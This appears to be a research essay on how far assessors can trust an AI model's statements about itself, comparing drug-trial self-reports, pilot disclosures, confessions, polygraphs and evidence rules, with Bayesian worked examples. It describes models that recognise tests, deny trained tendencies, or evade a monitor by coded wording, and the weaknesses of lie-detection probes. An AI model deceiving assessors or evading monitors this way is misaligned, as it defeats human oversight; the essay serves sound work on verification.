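This matters most for hidden aims. Auditors rely more on managers' statements where other evidence is scarce, as with intentions, but they can consider how often those managers have done what they said they would. A model may have no such record, and an update can make an old record irrelevant. When a model has no relevant record and faces no threat of prosecution, scarce evidence should make regulators more doubtful about its aims rather than more willing to trust its statements about them.

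A regulator could fine the provider whenever its model made a false statement about itself. That would give the provider a reason to improve the model's answers, but the provider could avoid fines more easily by training the model to decline such questions or hedge every reply.

Deterrence also works only on people who intend or tolerate the deception. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, and a large enough risk of prison might have stopped them. But a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company planning it, and fear of punishment won't prevent that. Regulators can still make the provider responsible for checking for it, as manufacturers are responsible for defects they did not intend.

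Regulators in other fields often accepted a company's word because checking it was expensive, but that reason rarely applies to a CV screener's rankings. An assessor can test the screener in an afternoon by submitting paired applications that differ in one fact and comparing how it ranks them. Inspectors can't run such a controlled experiment on a company, and an unannounced visit to an implant factory takes travel, staff and a laboratory.

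## What do medicine, aviation and the courts require before relying on a person's own account?

Medicine, aviation and the courts all depend on what people say about themselves. A doctor, for example, has to ask patients how much pain they are in, because pain cannot be inspected directly. People may be mistaken about themselves, and some have good reason to lie, so each field has developed its own safeguards.

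### Patients' reports in drug trials

A company that wants to market a drug as relieving pain must first show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug does so. The FDA accepts patients' answers to a questionnaire as evidence. It calls these answers patient-reported outcomes if they come directly from the patient, without a clinician's interpretation. *Patient-reported outcomes to support medical product labeling claims* (2007) gives the main reason for accepting them, which is that some effects of a disease and its treatment are known only to the patient.

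For example, in a trial that led to the 2011 approval of ruxolitinib, a drug for a bone marrow cancer, patients rated symptoms such as itching, night sweats and bone pain in a daily diary. After 24 weeks, the total score had at least halved for 46% of those taking the drug and 5% of those taking a placebo. The trial's main outcome was the size of the patients' spleens, which researchers measured with scans.

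The FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) describes how the agency reviews patient questionnaires before accepting them. Three of the properties it looks for would also make sense for an AI model.

Content validity means that the questions cover the right subject and that patients understand them correctly. To establish this for a fatigue questionnaire, researchers ask people with the disease what their tiredness is like, write questions based on the answers, and then have other patients explain what each question means to them. Good statistical results cannot make up for a lack of content validity. For the CV screener, a provider would need evidence that the screener answers a question about bias by describing its own rankings, not by giving a general opinion of discrimination. A model in Blandfort's experiments apparently misread a question of this kind when asked in general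 terms about choosing wrong answers for points.

Reliability means that patients whose condition has not changed give about the same answers a week later. The CV screener's 500 identical denials would easily pass this test, but a system can repeat the same answer whether or not it is true.

The third test is whether a measure detects change, and the broken thermometer would fail it. Researchers take patients whose condition has improved or worsened by some other measure and check that their scores have changed too. A provider could do the same by training versions of its screener to favour one ethnic group by 0, 2, 5 and 10 percentage points. It would then ask each version how many of 100 equally qualified applicants from each group it would shortlist. The question passes if the gap in their answers grows with the gap in their rankings. Ferrara's model would have failed a test like this,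 because its answers never named an injected pain state that strongly affected its choices.

The FDA has since extended its advice beyond questionnaires. Its *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), finalised that October, covers how to choose a suitable measure for a trial. The 2022 draft described four types of measure, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Encourages Development of Patient-Focused Clinical Outcome Assessments*: reports by patients, reports by observers such as parents, reports by clinicians, and tests of performance such as a timed walk. Citeline's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Guidance* counts eight components of evidence in the draft that a company can use to support its choice, including evidence that nothing outside the intended subject influences the scores too much. This would be hard to show for a model's ratings of its own states, since in *Don't Ask*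 the ratings often followed the wrong state and the question itself changed the state.

Individual answers can be unreliable even on a well-validated questionnaire. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report relief because they expect it, so the FDA rarely considers a trial adequate to support claims based on patients' reports if they know which treatment they are getting. When nobody knows who has the placebo, both groups expect about the same relief, and the effect of that expectation largely cancels out when researchers compare them. The FDA relies on the difference between the groups. A single denial from a CV-screening model has no comparison group, so nothing cancels out the effect of the model's training.

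The analogy also has a more basic limit. The FDA accepts a patient's word about pain because the drug is meant to relieve pain, and only the patient can feel it. Researchers testing a blood pressure drug measure the patient's blood pressure with a cuff. A CV screener's bias is more like blood pressure, because anyone with access to the product can measure it.

A model's hidden aim is more like pain, since no instrument measures it directly. But when patients can't report reliably, as with infants, the FDA keeps the same standards for self-reports and encourages observers to record what they can see, such as crying. It discourages them from guessing how the child feels. The same approach would suit a model whose answers about its aims have never passed a validation test.

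### Pilots who can lose their licence by telling the truth

American airline pilots must renew their medical certificate every six or twelve months, depending on their age. They fill in a form from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about their diagnoses, medication and recent visits to doctors. An examiner then sees them briefly and will probably not discover a past depression that they left off the form.

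Pilots who disclose a condition may be unable to fly for months while the FAA reviews it, and may lose their career. Lying to the FAA about a condition is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Many pilots seem to worry more about being grounded than about being prosecuted. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 pilots and found that 56% said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their certificate. About 27% said they had withheld or misrepresented information on a written health questionnaire for the same reason. The respondents were volunteers, so the true rates could be higher or lower. In 2023, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation also concluded that pilots' reluctance to disclose mental health conditions limited the FAA's ability to reduce the risk from those conditions.

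Investigators discovered the scale of the problem by matching the names of more than 40,000 pilots in Northern California with social security records, in an operation that became public in 2005. About 3,200 pilots held a current medical certificate while receiving benefits, in some cases for disabling conditions. Prosecutors charged about 40 of them.

The FAA later added a question about disability benefits to its form. Unlike an answer about symptoms, the answer to this question can be checked against another agency's records, but the agencies still had to compare their records. In 2023, the FAA said it had been investigating about 4,800 pilots, all military veterans receiving disability benefits, who might have given it incorrect or false information. By then it had closed about half the cases and ordered about 60 pilots to stop flying while it reviewed their records.

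A mismatch between two records doesn't show which one is wrong. A pilot might have hidden a bad back from the FAA or exaggerated it to get benefits, and some pilots probably misunderstood the form. The 4,800 investigations led to only 60 groundings, which suggests that most of the discrepancies posed no immediate danger. Matching records is therefore a good way to find cases to investigate, even when it can't settle them.

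### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

Pilots are much more open about their mistakes when they report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds but NASA runs.

The US aviation reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

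NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who meets these conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.
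- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. It does not normally verify them, and it warns that they are submitted voluntarily and can't show how common a problem is. They are useful because a single report can point to a confusing chart or a badly placed runway sign, which someone can then check.

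The FAA couldn't simply extend this protection to medical forms. A pilot who honestly reports having seizures still has to stop flying. Immunity works for reports to NASA because nobody uses them to decide whether a pilot is fit to fly. A conformity assessment requires that kind of decision about a product, so a regulator can protect a provider from punishment for disclosing a fault but can't promise to approve the product.

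### Why a confession needs support

In 1660, an English servant named John Perry confessed that he, his mother and his brother had killed his master, who had disappeared. All three were hanged, but the master came home two years later. Cases like this persuaded many courts that people sometimes confess to crimes that never happened.

The US Supreme Court set out the modern federal rule in two decisions in December 1954. In *Opper v. United States*, a businessman had told investigators that he gave money to a government employee. The court held that prosecutors must produce substantial independent evidence that such an admission is trustworthy, though they need not prove the whole crime without it. In *Smith v. United States*, the government calculated a taxpayer's undeclared income from his statement of what he had owned at the start of the period under investigation. The court required support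 for this statement too, reasoning that a suspect under pressure may be confused as well as dishonest, and that the police should investigate beyond the suspect's own words.

Under *Smith*, prosecutors can support a statement by proving the crime with other evidence or by showing that the statement itself is reliable. For a CV screener that reports that it is biased, the first would mean testing its rankings for bias. The second might mean checking its other answers from the same interview, such as which applications it had rejected.

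Accurate details can make a false confession look credible. *The Substance of False Confessions* (Garrett, 2010) examined the cases of 40 people who confessed to crimes and were later cleared by DNA tests. According to the police, all but two had supplied accurate details of the crime, often ones that only the culprit could have known. Because these people were innocent, the details must usually have come from the police. An assessor can make the same mistake by asking a model whether it marks down applicants from a certain district and then treating a detailed "yes" as new evidence. A detail supports the model's account only if it was absent from the question and the rest of the prompt.

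### Statements against interest

Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what the speaker said is true, because the speaker isn't there to face questions. US federal courts make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. If the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability and is offered in a criminal case, the court also requires supporting circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy.

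The hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest covers only the parts that damage the speaker. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's car. He admitted to transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the admission did not make the accusation admissible, since mixing truth with falsehood is an effective way to lie. By the same reasoning, the criticisms in Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report do not support the review's favourable verdict.

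A model has no money or liberty to lose, so its admissions are never against its interest in the legal sense. The nearest equivalent is an answer that its training discouraged, such as an admission of bias from a screening model trained to deny it. But if the provider used confession training, which rewards admissions, this reason for believing them no longer applies. An assessor needs to know which kind of training the model had before giving an admission extra weight.

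### The polygraph

Courts have also had to decide whether to trust a machine designed to detect lies. A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure during questioning. In 1923, a federal appeals court in *Frye v. United States* rejected an early version because scientists did not generally accept it, and American courts have mostly remained hostile to polygraph evidence since. In 1998, the Supreme Court upheld a complete ban on such evidence in military trials, citing the lack of consensus on its reliability.

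The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a research review for the US government, concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, but far from perfectly. In the median laboratory result, a randomly chosen liar had a 0.86 probability of looking more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. The council thought the test would probably do worse in practice, and noted that people might learn to beat it.

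It was most critical of using polygraphs to screen employees for spies. Suppose 10,000 employees include 10 spies, and the test is somewhat better than in the typical laboratory study. The council calculated the results for two ways of setting the pass mark:

| Aim of the pass mark | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most of the spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
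| Accuse few innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With either pass mark, nearly everyone who fails is innocent, and some spies pass. The council judged the test too inaccurate to rely on for this purpose.

Current lie detectors for models are weaker still. The Apollo probe scored about 0.75 on the same measure when researchers tested it on lies that models had learned in training. If serious hidden aims are rare, a regulator who screened every new model with such a probe would get a similar table. The probe would be more useful where other evidence has already raised a suspicion, much as the polygraph works better on a specific incident than in general screening.

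### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts have no evidence rule specifically for AI output. The committee of judges and lawyers that advises on these rules has been trying to draft one since 2023. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the draft of Rule 707 released for public comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, if it came from a human witness. The court could admit such evidence only if it met the standards for expert testimony.

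The comments were mixed. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while groups including the American Civil Liberties Union said that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, published the redraft that the committee preferred in May. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would have to establish that it:

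1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of the last three points, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts had examined it. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, which now looks optimistic. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

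Suppose Rule 707 took effect and a rejected applicant sued an employer that used the CV screener. The employer's personnel manager testifies that she asked the screener whether it discriminated and it said no. If she had asked a human recruiter instead, he would have been an ordinary witness describing his own conduct. Rule 702 would not apply to him, so on a literal reading Rule 707 would not apply to the screener either.

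The applicant's lawyer could reply that the denial is really an expert conclusion, because it takes special expertise to say how a language model treats thousands of applicants. The result might depend on the denial's wording. "I consider only skills and experience" resembles ordinary testimony, but "my shortlisting rates differ by less than one percentage point" sounds like a statistician's.

If the rule did apply, the denial would probably be inadmissible without much better evidence than anyone has now. Under the committee's draft note, courts would consider whether someone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. The closest validation study is Blandfort's, in which models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost unrelated to what they did.

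If the rule did not apply, the denial would fall into a gap in evidence law. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out that no rule clearly prevents an ordinary witness from repeating what an AI system "told" them (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, which would exclude some and admit others under the existing exceptions.

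Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is probably the wrong tool, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Most of the rule's exceptions also assume a human speaker, as Pace University's law school blog notes. One exception admits a person's statement of a current intention, feeling or pain, which courts trust partly because people normally know what they intend and feel. If judges applied this exception unchanged to models, it would admit models' statements about their aims and internal states, which are among the hardest self-reports to verify.

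These rules would bind only US federal courts. A notified body in the EU could still use the committee's list of questions when a provider submits a model's answers as evidence.

### Which safeguards would work on a model

Validating the questions would be easier with a model than with patients. A provider can create versions of its CV screener with known faults and question each one thousands of times. But the results would go out of date sooner, because a new system prompt or further training could change how the screener answers. The provider would then have to validate the questions again.

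Checking claims against records also works for logged actions, such as how many applications the screener opened, but records can't show whether it gave every candidate careful thought.

Protection for disclosure would have to cover the provider, because the provider decides which version of a model to submit and what to tell the regulator. A regulator could adapt the FAA's terms. A company that promptly reported that its screener had described itself as biased would avoid a fine, unless the company had introduced the bias deliberately. It would still have to test the rankings and correct any bias before selling the product. A neutral body could collect these reports and pass on the details without names. This would be especially useful where several companies have built products on the same general-purpose model, since a fault in one product may well be present in the others. Without such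 a system, a company could be unaware of a problem that another had already found, as TWA's pilots were in 1974.

An oath would add little, since a model can recite one but faces no penalty for perjury.

Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that cross-examination can't expose the flaws in machine-generated evidence, and that litigants need other ways to challenge it. Unlike a thermometer, a language model can at least answer follow-up questions. An assessor can also ask it the same question in a thousand separate sessions, which a barrister can't do with a witness. But contradictory answers are weaker evidence of lying than they would be in court, because a model's choice of words is partly random.

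Reputation protects the courts from false testimony because witnesses expect to need their good name again, but a model has no such concern. An assessor could still record how often one version's statements about itself were true, but the provider may replace that version before the record is long enough to be useful.

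## How far should a model's answer change an assessor's estimate?

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% probability that the CV screener has a prohibited tendency, such as favouring certain ethnic groups. The screener denies it. How far the estimate should fall depends on how often models with the tendency deny having it, compared with models without it.

Doctors face the same problem with test results, and a formula called Bayes' rule solves it:

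odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability means odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview of medical testing, gives the example of a test with a likelihood ratio of 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the result with the disease divided by its probability without it. If a patient had a 10% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to 53% and a negative result would lower it to 3%. A result with a ratio of 1 would leave it at 10%.

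Forensic scientists use the same ratio to tell courts how strongly a finding supports one account over another. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, translates ratios into words. For ratios from about 1 to 3, the findings "do not assist" in choosing between the accounts. From 3 to 10, they are "slightly more probable" under one account, and from 10 to 100, "more probable".

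### A worked example

The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose models with the tendency deny it 95% of the time, and models without it deny it 99% of the time. The calculation for a denial has four steps:

1. The odds before the answer are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99 = 0.96.
3. The odds after the answer are 0.111 × 0.96 = 0.107.
4. As a probability, that is 0.107/1.107 = 9.6%.

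An admission has a ratio of 0.05/0.01 = 5. It raises the odds to 0.556 and the probability to 36%.

Counting models gives the same results. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the tendency and 900 do not. The affected models give 95 denials and the others give 891, so 95 of the 986 denials, or 9.6%, are false.

Now suppose that honesty training, such as the confession training OpenAI tried, makes 80% of affected models admit the tendency, while 2% of unaffected models admit it falsely. The table shows the effect, along with that of a clean result from each of two imaginary lie detectors. One is right 82% of the time about both affected and unaffected models, and the other 65% of the time.

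| Evidence | Affected models (of 100) | Unaffected models (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, no honesty training | 95 | 891 | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Admission, no honesty training | 5 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Denial after honesty training | 20 | 882 | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| Admission after honesty training | 80 | 18 | 40 | 82% |
| Clean result, 82% detector | 18 | 738 | 0.22 | 2.4% |
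| Clean result, 65% detector | 35 | 585 | 0.54 | 5.6% |

A ratio below 1 is evidence that the tendency is absent, and its reciprocal measures how strong that evidence is. The reciprocal is 1.04 for the untrained model's denial and 1.9 for the weaker detector's clean result, so neither is helpful on the Regulator's scale. It is 4.9 for the trained model's denial, slightly more than the better detector's 4.6.

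The figures of 82% and 65% are the balanced accuracies of the reasoning judge and the best probe in *Did you lie?*. If a detector with 65% balanced accuracy caught 40% of affected models and cleared 90% of the others, a clean result would lower the estimate only to 6.9%. If it caught 90% and cleared 40%, a clean result would lower it to 2.7%. An assessor therefore needs to know both rates. Even these estimates give a clean result too much weight, since a lie detector can miss a tendency that the model is unaware of.

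### Asking a hundred times

If each denial were separate evidence, the assessor could multiply by 0.96 for each of a hundred denials, and the estimate would fall from 10% to 0.18%. A provider could then clear almost any model by asking it often enough.

That calculation would be right if every affected model admitted the tendency at random in 5% of its answers, and a hundred denials in a row would then be quite informative. But the 5% could also be an average across models that behave differently. Suppose 90% of affected models always deny the tendency and the other 10% admit it half the time, while 98% of unaffected models always deny it and the other 2% admit it half the time. The rates for a single answer are the same as before. After a hundred denials, the assessor can rule out the models that sometimes admit it, which leaves 90 affected models and 882 unaffected ones. The estimate is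 then 9.3%, and more denials would not lower it.

Models trained to deny a tendency are probably closer to the second case. Asking a model the same question repeatedly removes the randomness in its answers, but randomness may not be the main problem. Blandfort found that two halves of the models' predictions agreed with each other, although the predictions hardly matched the models' behaviour.

Asking other models doesn't solve the problem either, because their errors can overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the answers of nine AI judges with the majority view of 100 people and found that the nine were worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected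 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

A second model from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, is an especially poor check on a model's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models' errors are substantially more correlated than those of other models.

The same caution applies to combining a denial with a detector's result. After honesty training, 20 of the 100 affected models still deny the tendency. If the 82% detector misses 18% of these at random, about four pass both checks, along with 723 unaffected models, and the estimate falls to 0.5%. But models that are good at concealment may pass both. If all 18 affected models that the detector misses also deny the tendency, the estimate is 2.4%, the same as with the detector alone. The Forensic Science Regulator calls the mistake of treating related findings as separate evidence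 "double-counting" and tells experts to consider whether findings are independent before combining them.

### Where the error rates would come from

To measure these rates, researchers need models already known to have or lack the tendency. They would put the assessor's question to both groups and count the denials and admissions in each. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) recommends validating methods under casework conditions. For the CV screener, this would mean using the same system prompt, wording and type of model as in the assessment.

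For hiring bias, paired applications can identify the biased screeners, but they also make a screener's answer largely unnecessary.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers studying deliberate deception lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One case they discuss resembles the CV screener. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have learned a habit of criticising certain nationalities. The summaries alone don't show which, so it is unclear whether a deception detector should flag them.

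The error rates of model organisms, the obvious substitute, depend heavily on how researchers made them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models were easier to audit when they had learned their flaw from synthetic documents than from demonstrations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Using a tool that describes a model's activations in words, an investigator identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time when a model had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's outputs. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into the model's original training, which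 is closer to how a real flaw might arise. An assessor who relied on the detection rate for the easiest training method would therefore be much more reassured than they should be when the tool found no flaw.

Models trained by the same method can differ widely in how often they admit their failures. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The researchers also restarted training ten times from the same saved midpoint, changing only the later randomness, and the resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

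Admitting a wrong sum is different from admitting a prohibited tendency, but the range of admission rates shows how much they could affect an assessor's estimate. If 90% of affected models admitted the tendency and 2% of unaffected models falsely admitted it, a denial would lower the assessor's estimate from 10% to 1.1%. If only 26% of affected models admitted it, a denial would lower the estimate to just 7.7%. A provider that measured the admission rate on one version of its screener and sold a retrained version could be wrong by that much.

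False admissions also affect the estimate. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted some flaws up to 20% of the time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw and have learned never to admit it, as Sheshadri and colleagues tried to train theirs to do, while the other 900 falsely admit it 20% of the time. All 100 affected models and 720 of the unaffected ones would deny the flaw, so a denial would raise the estimate from 10% to 12%.

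### When nobody knows the rates

Nobody has measured these rates for most products and most questions. Without them, an assessor should not change the estimate after a denial, and should treat an admission as a reason to run tests. Similarly, the Forensic Science Regulator says that experts who expect a ratio of about 1 whatever they observe should tell the client that the method may not be able to address the question.

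The assessor can also work backwards from the result the provider needs. Suppose the assessor's initial estimate is a 10% probability that the screener has the tendency, and the regulator will accept 1%. The odds must then fall by a factor of 11. If 2% of unaffected models falsely admit the tendency, a denial lowers the odds that much only if at least 91% of affected models admit it. To be 95% confident of such a rate, the provider would need to test about 34 affected models and have all of them admit the tendency. The models would also need to have acquired it in different ways, because 34 near-copies would provide little more evidence than one model.

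An unknown detection rate also limits what an audit can show. When an audit finds four faults, the total is probably about five if the audit is known to catch 80% of faults, and about 40 if it catches 10%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that when the rate is unknown, such an audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned a system is. If detection gets worse as models grow, their audited score can stay level while their true alignment declines.

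### False precision

A critic could object that these calculations turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. The starting 10% and the 80% admission rate are both guesses, so a result of "2.2%" looks more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. The Forensic Science Regulator has a similar worry about jurors. In its guidance, it tells experts to give only an order of magnitude and a verbal description when data are limited, and requires them to say when they are relying on experience alone.

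However, an assessor who avoids numbers still has to assume something about the rates. *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) criticises forensic experts who state conclusions as certain. Such a conclusion rests on the judgement that the findings would be impossible under any other explanation. Likewise, an assessor who concludes from a denial alone that a model has no hidden aim is assuming that models with hidden aims never deny them. An assessor who ignores the denial is also assuming something, that models with and without a hidden aim deny having one about equally often. That assumption is much easier to defend, but it could be wrong for a model with effective honesty training.

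Writing the rates down lets the provider or another assessor challenge them and shows which guesses matter. With the rates for untrained models, an assessor who started at 30% instead of 10% would end at 29% after a denial. Two assessors with those starting estimates would still disagree about the screener, but they would agree that its answer should barely change either estimate.

The rates are guesses, so an assessor should report a range of estimates. If the admission rate is between 26% and 90%, the estimate after a denial is between 1.1% and 7.7%. If the regulator's limit is 5%, the assessor cannot tell from the denial whether the screener passes.

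## When should corroboration be required, and of what kind?

If an assessor can seldom determine from a model's denial whether a product passes, regulators have to specify what other evidence the assessor needs and decide whether the denial belongs in the file.

### Exclude, follow up or validate

Šekrst makes the best case for exclusion. Weak evidence does little harm if readers discount it, but she argues that a trained denial misleads them because it is worded like a first-hand report, so they treat it as one. Courts similarly exclude some evidence because a jury is likely to give it more weight than it deserves. An official who reads that a CV screener "consistently denied bias" may feel reassured even if the next sentence warns against it.

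She would admit a model's report about its inner states only if it met three conditions:

- The answer stays the same under different wordings of the question, including ones that presuppose the opposite.
- The word "I" refers to the system itself under all of those wordings.
- Either no stage of training made the statement the model's default answer, or an experiment has shown that changing an internal state changes the report. The researchers must have identified that state without relying on the model's reports.

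Every kind of statement in her own data failed at least one condition. She doesn't think the standard is impossible to meet, and counts the concept-injection experiments on Claude as a real, though unreliable, example of a report that depends on an internal state.

Excluding all self-reports would also exclude admissions of faults. If the CV screener reports that it marks down applicants from a certain district, an assessor would be careless to ignore this, because a simple test could show whether it is true. Šekrst's argument is strongest for claims about consciousness, which nobody can test independently.

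Using self-reports only as leads avoids this loss, much as police can follow up a tip they couldn't use in court. Shenoy and colleagues, for example, trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a reader might have noticed nothing. With the researchers' introspection adapter attached, seven of the nine produced at least one self-report that they would comply with harmful requests. None mentioned the cipher, but an investigator would have known what to look for.

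However, many leads are false. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested such adapters on seven hidden behaviours and found that their success ranged from almost perfect to zero. When an adapter could not find the real behaviour, it reported nonexistent ones at rates above 95%. A new kind of adapter, trained on the audited model and its training data, roughly halved the rate of false reports, but an outside assessor would need that data to build one.

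Under a rule that treats self-reports only as leads, a developer would also get no credit for honesty training that made its model's denials informative.

The remaining option is to admit a self-report once the provider has validated it for the question asked. Blandfort leans toward this option, calling self-testimony a "generic forecast that requires validation". But validation adds little for reports about bias, which the provider must measure anyway, and is hardly possible for reports about hidden aims, because researchers have almost no natural examples of them.

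Validation could help most with properties that are measurable but expensive to measure. A provider whose agent works on tasks lasting several days might measure its conduct on 50 of them, compare the results with the model's predictions of its own conduct, and use the predictions to choose which of the remaining tasks to test. This approach is unproven, and the models Blandfort tested predicted their conduct in long tasks poorly.

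An assessor can combine these positions by investigating every admission, giving denials no weight by default, and letting a provider ask for an exception if it has measured the error rates of its model's answers.

### The audit gap

Two papers from May 2026 disagree about what evidence should support claims about AI systems. Both are relevant to what evidence an assessor should require besides a model's self-report, though neither is mainly about self-reports.

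Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators rely on behavioural tests to prove more than they can. A model that hides an aim throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, however well evaluators design them.

A review of 21 laws, codes and other instruments defines the "audit gap" as the distance between the access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can get. It measures the gap on a scale that runs from querying a model, through reading its documents and seeing some of its internals, to full access and finally verification by the state. California's SB 53 got the worst rating. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, got the best because it is mostly limited to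 properties that tests can measure.

The ratings involve judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal texts. Some ratings also don't follow the definition. By the researchers' own account, SB 53 accepts developers' tests and documents as evidence, and outsiders can often obtain both. The gap under SB 53 is mainly between that evidence and the claim it is meant to support, so more access alone might not close it.

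Their table of claim types is more useful to an assessor than the ratings:

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness is within set bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

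Internal evidence is needed, but Seth and Sankarapu admit that interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is not mature enough to close the gap. They therefore want the law to limit the weight of behavioural evidence for claims of absence, but propose only a voluntary pilot for internal evidence.

In the pilot, a provider makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The provider supports the claim with a probe that reads the relevant property from the model's activations, an experiment showing which components the refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator tries to reproduce all three within a fixed computing budget, using thresholds set in advance, and publishes the result even if the attempt fails.

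The pilot accepts only claims that an evaluator can decide with a set of test cases. No such set exists for claims like "this model has no hidden aim", which most worry the pilot's designers, so the pilot would not test them. The thresholds may also be too high. A probe would have to score at least 0.95, a figure based on early results for lie detection, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In *Did you lie?*, the same type of probe scored about 0.75 on lies that models had learned in training.

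### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) have the opposite worry, that regulators will refuse to approve useful systems until someone can explain how they work. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains reach decisions. They rely instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

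The researchers would approve a model for a particular use rather than in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which consultants with AI did better on many tasks than consultants without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem. Similarly, a screening model that ranks accountants fairly may be unfair to nurses.

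Their scheme, calibrated verification, requires a use to have a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring after release, an accountable organisation, a way for affected people to object, and conditions for withdrawal. If one is missing, strength in the others can't make up for it. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Konrad and colleagues point out that a rejected applicant has no meaningful way to challenge the tool's role, and that nothing triggers the tool's withdrawal if a disparity persists.

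They also cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internal representations and how well the model's output dealt with them. That gap is a good reason to test the screener's rankings even if its internals look fair. It is a weaker argument against using internal evidence to find a hidden aim, because an assessor who finds one does not have to correct it.

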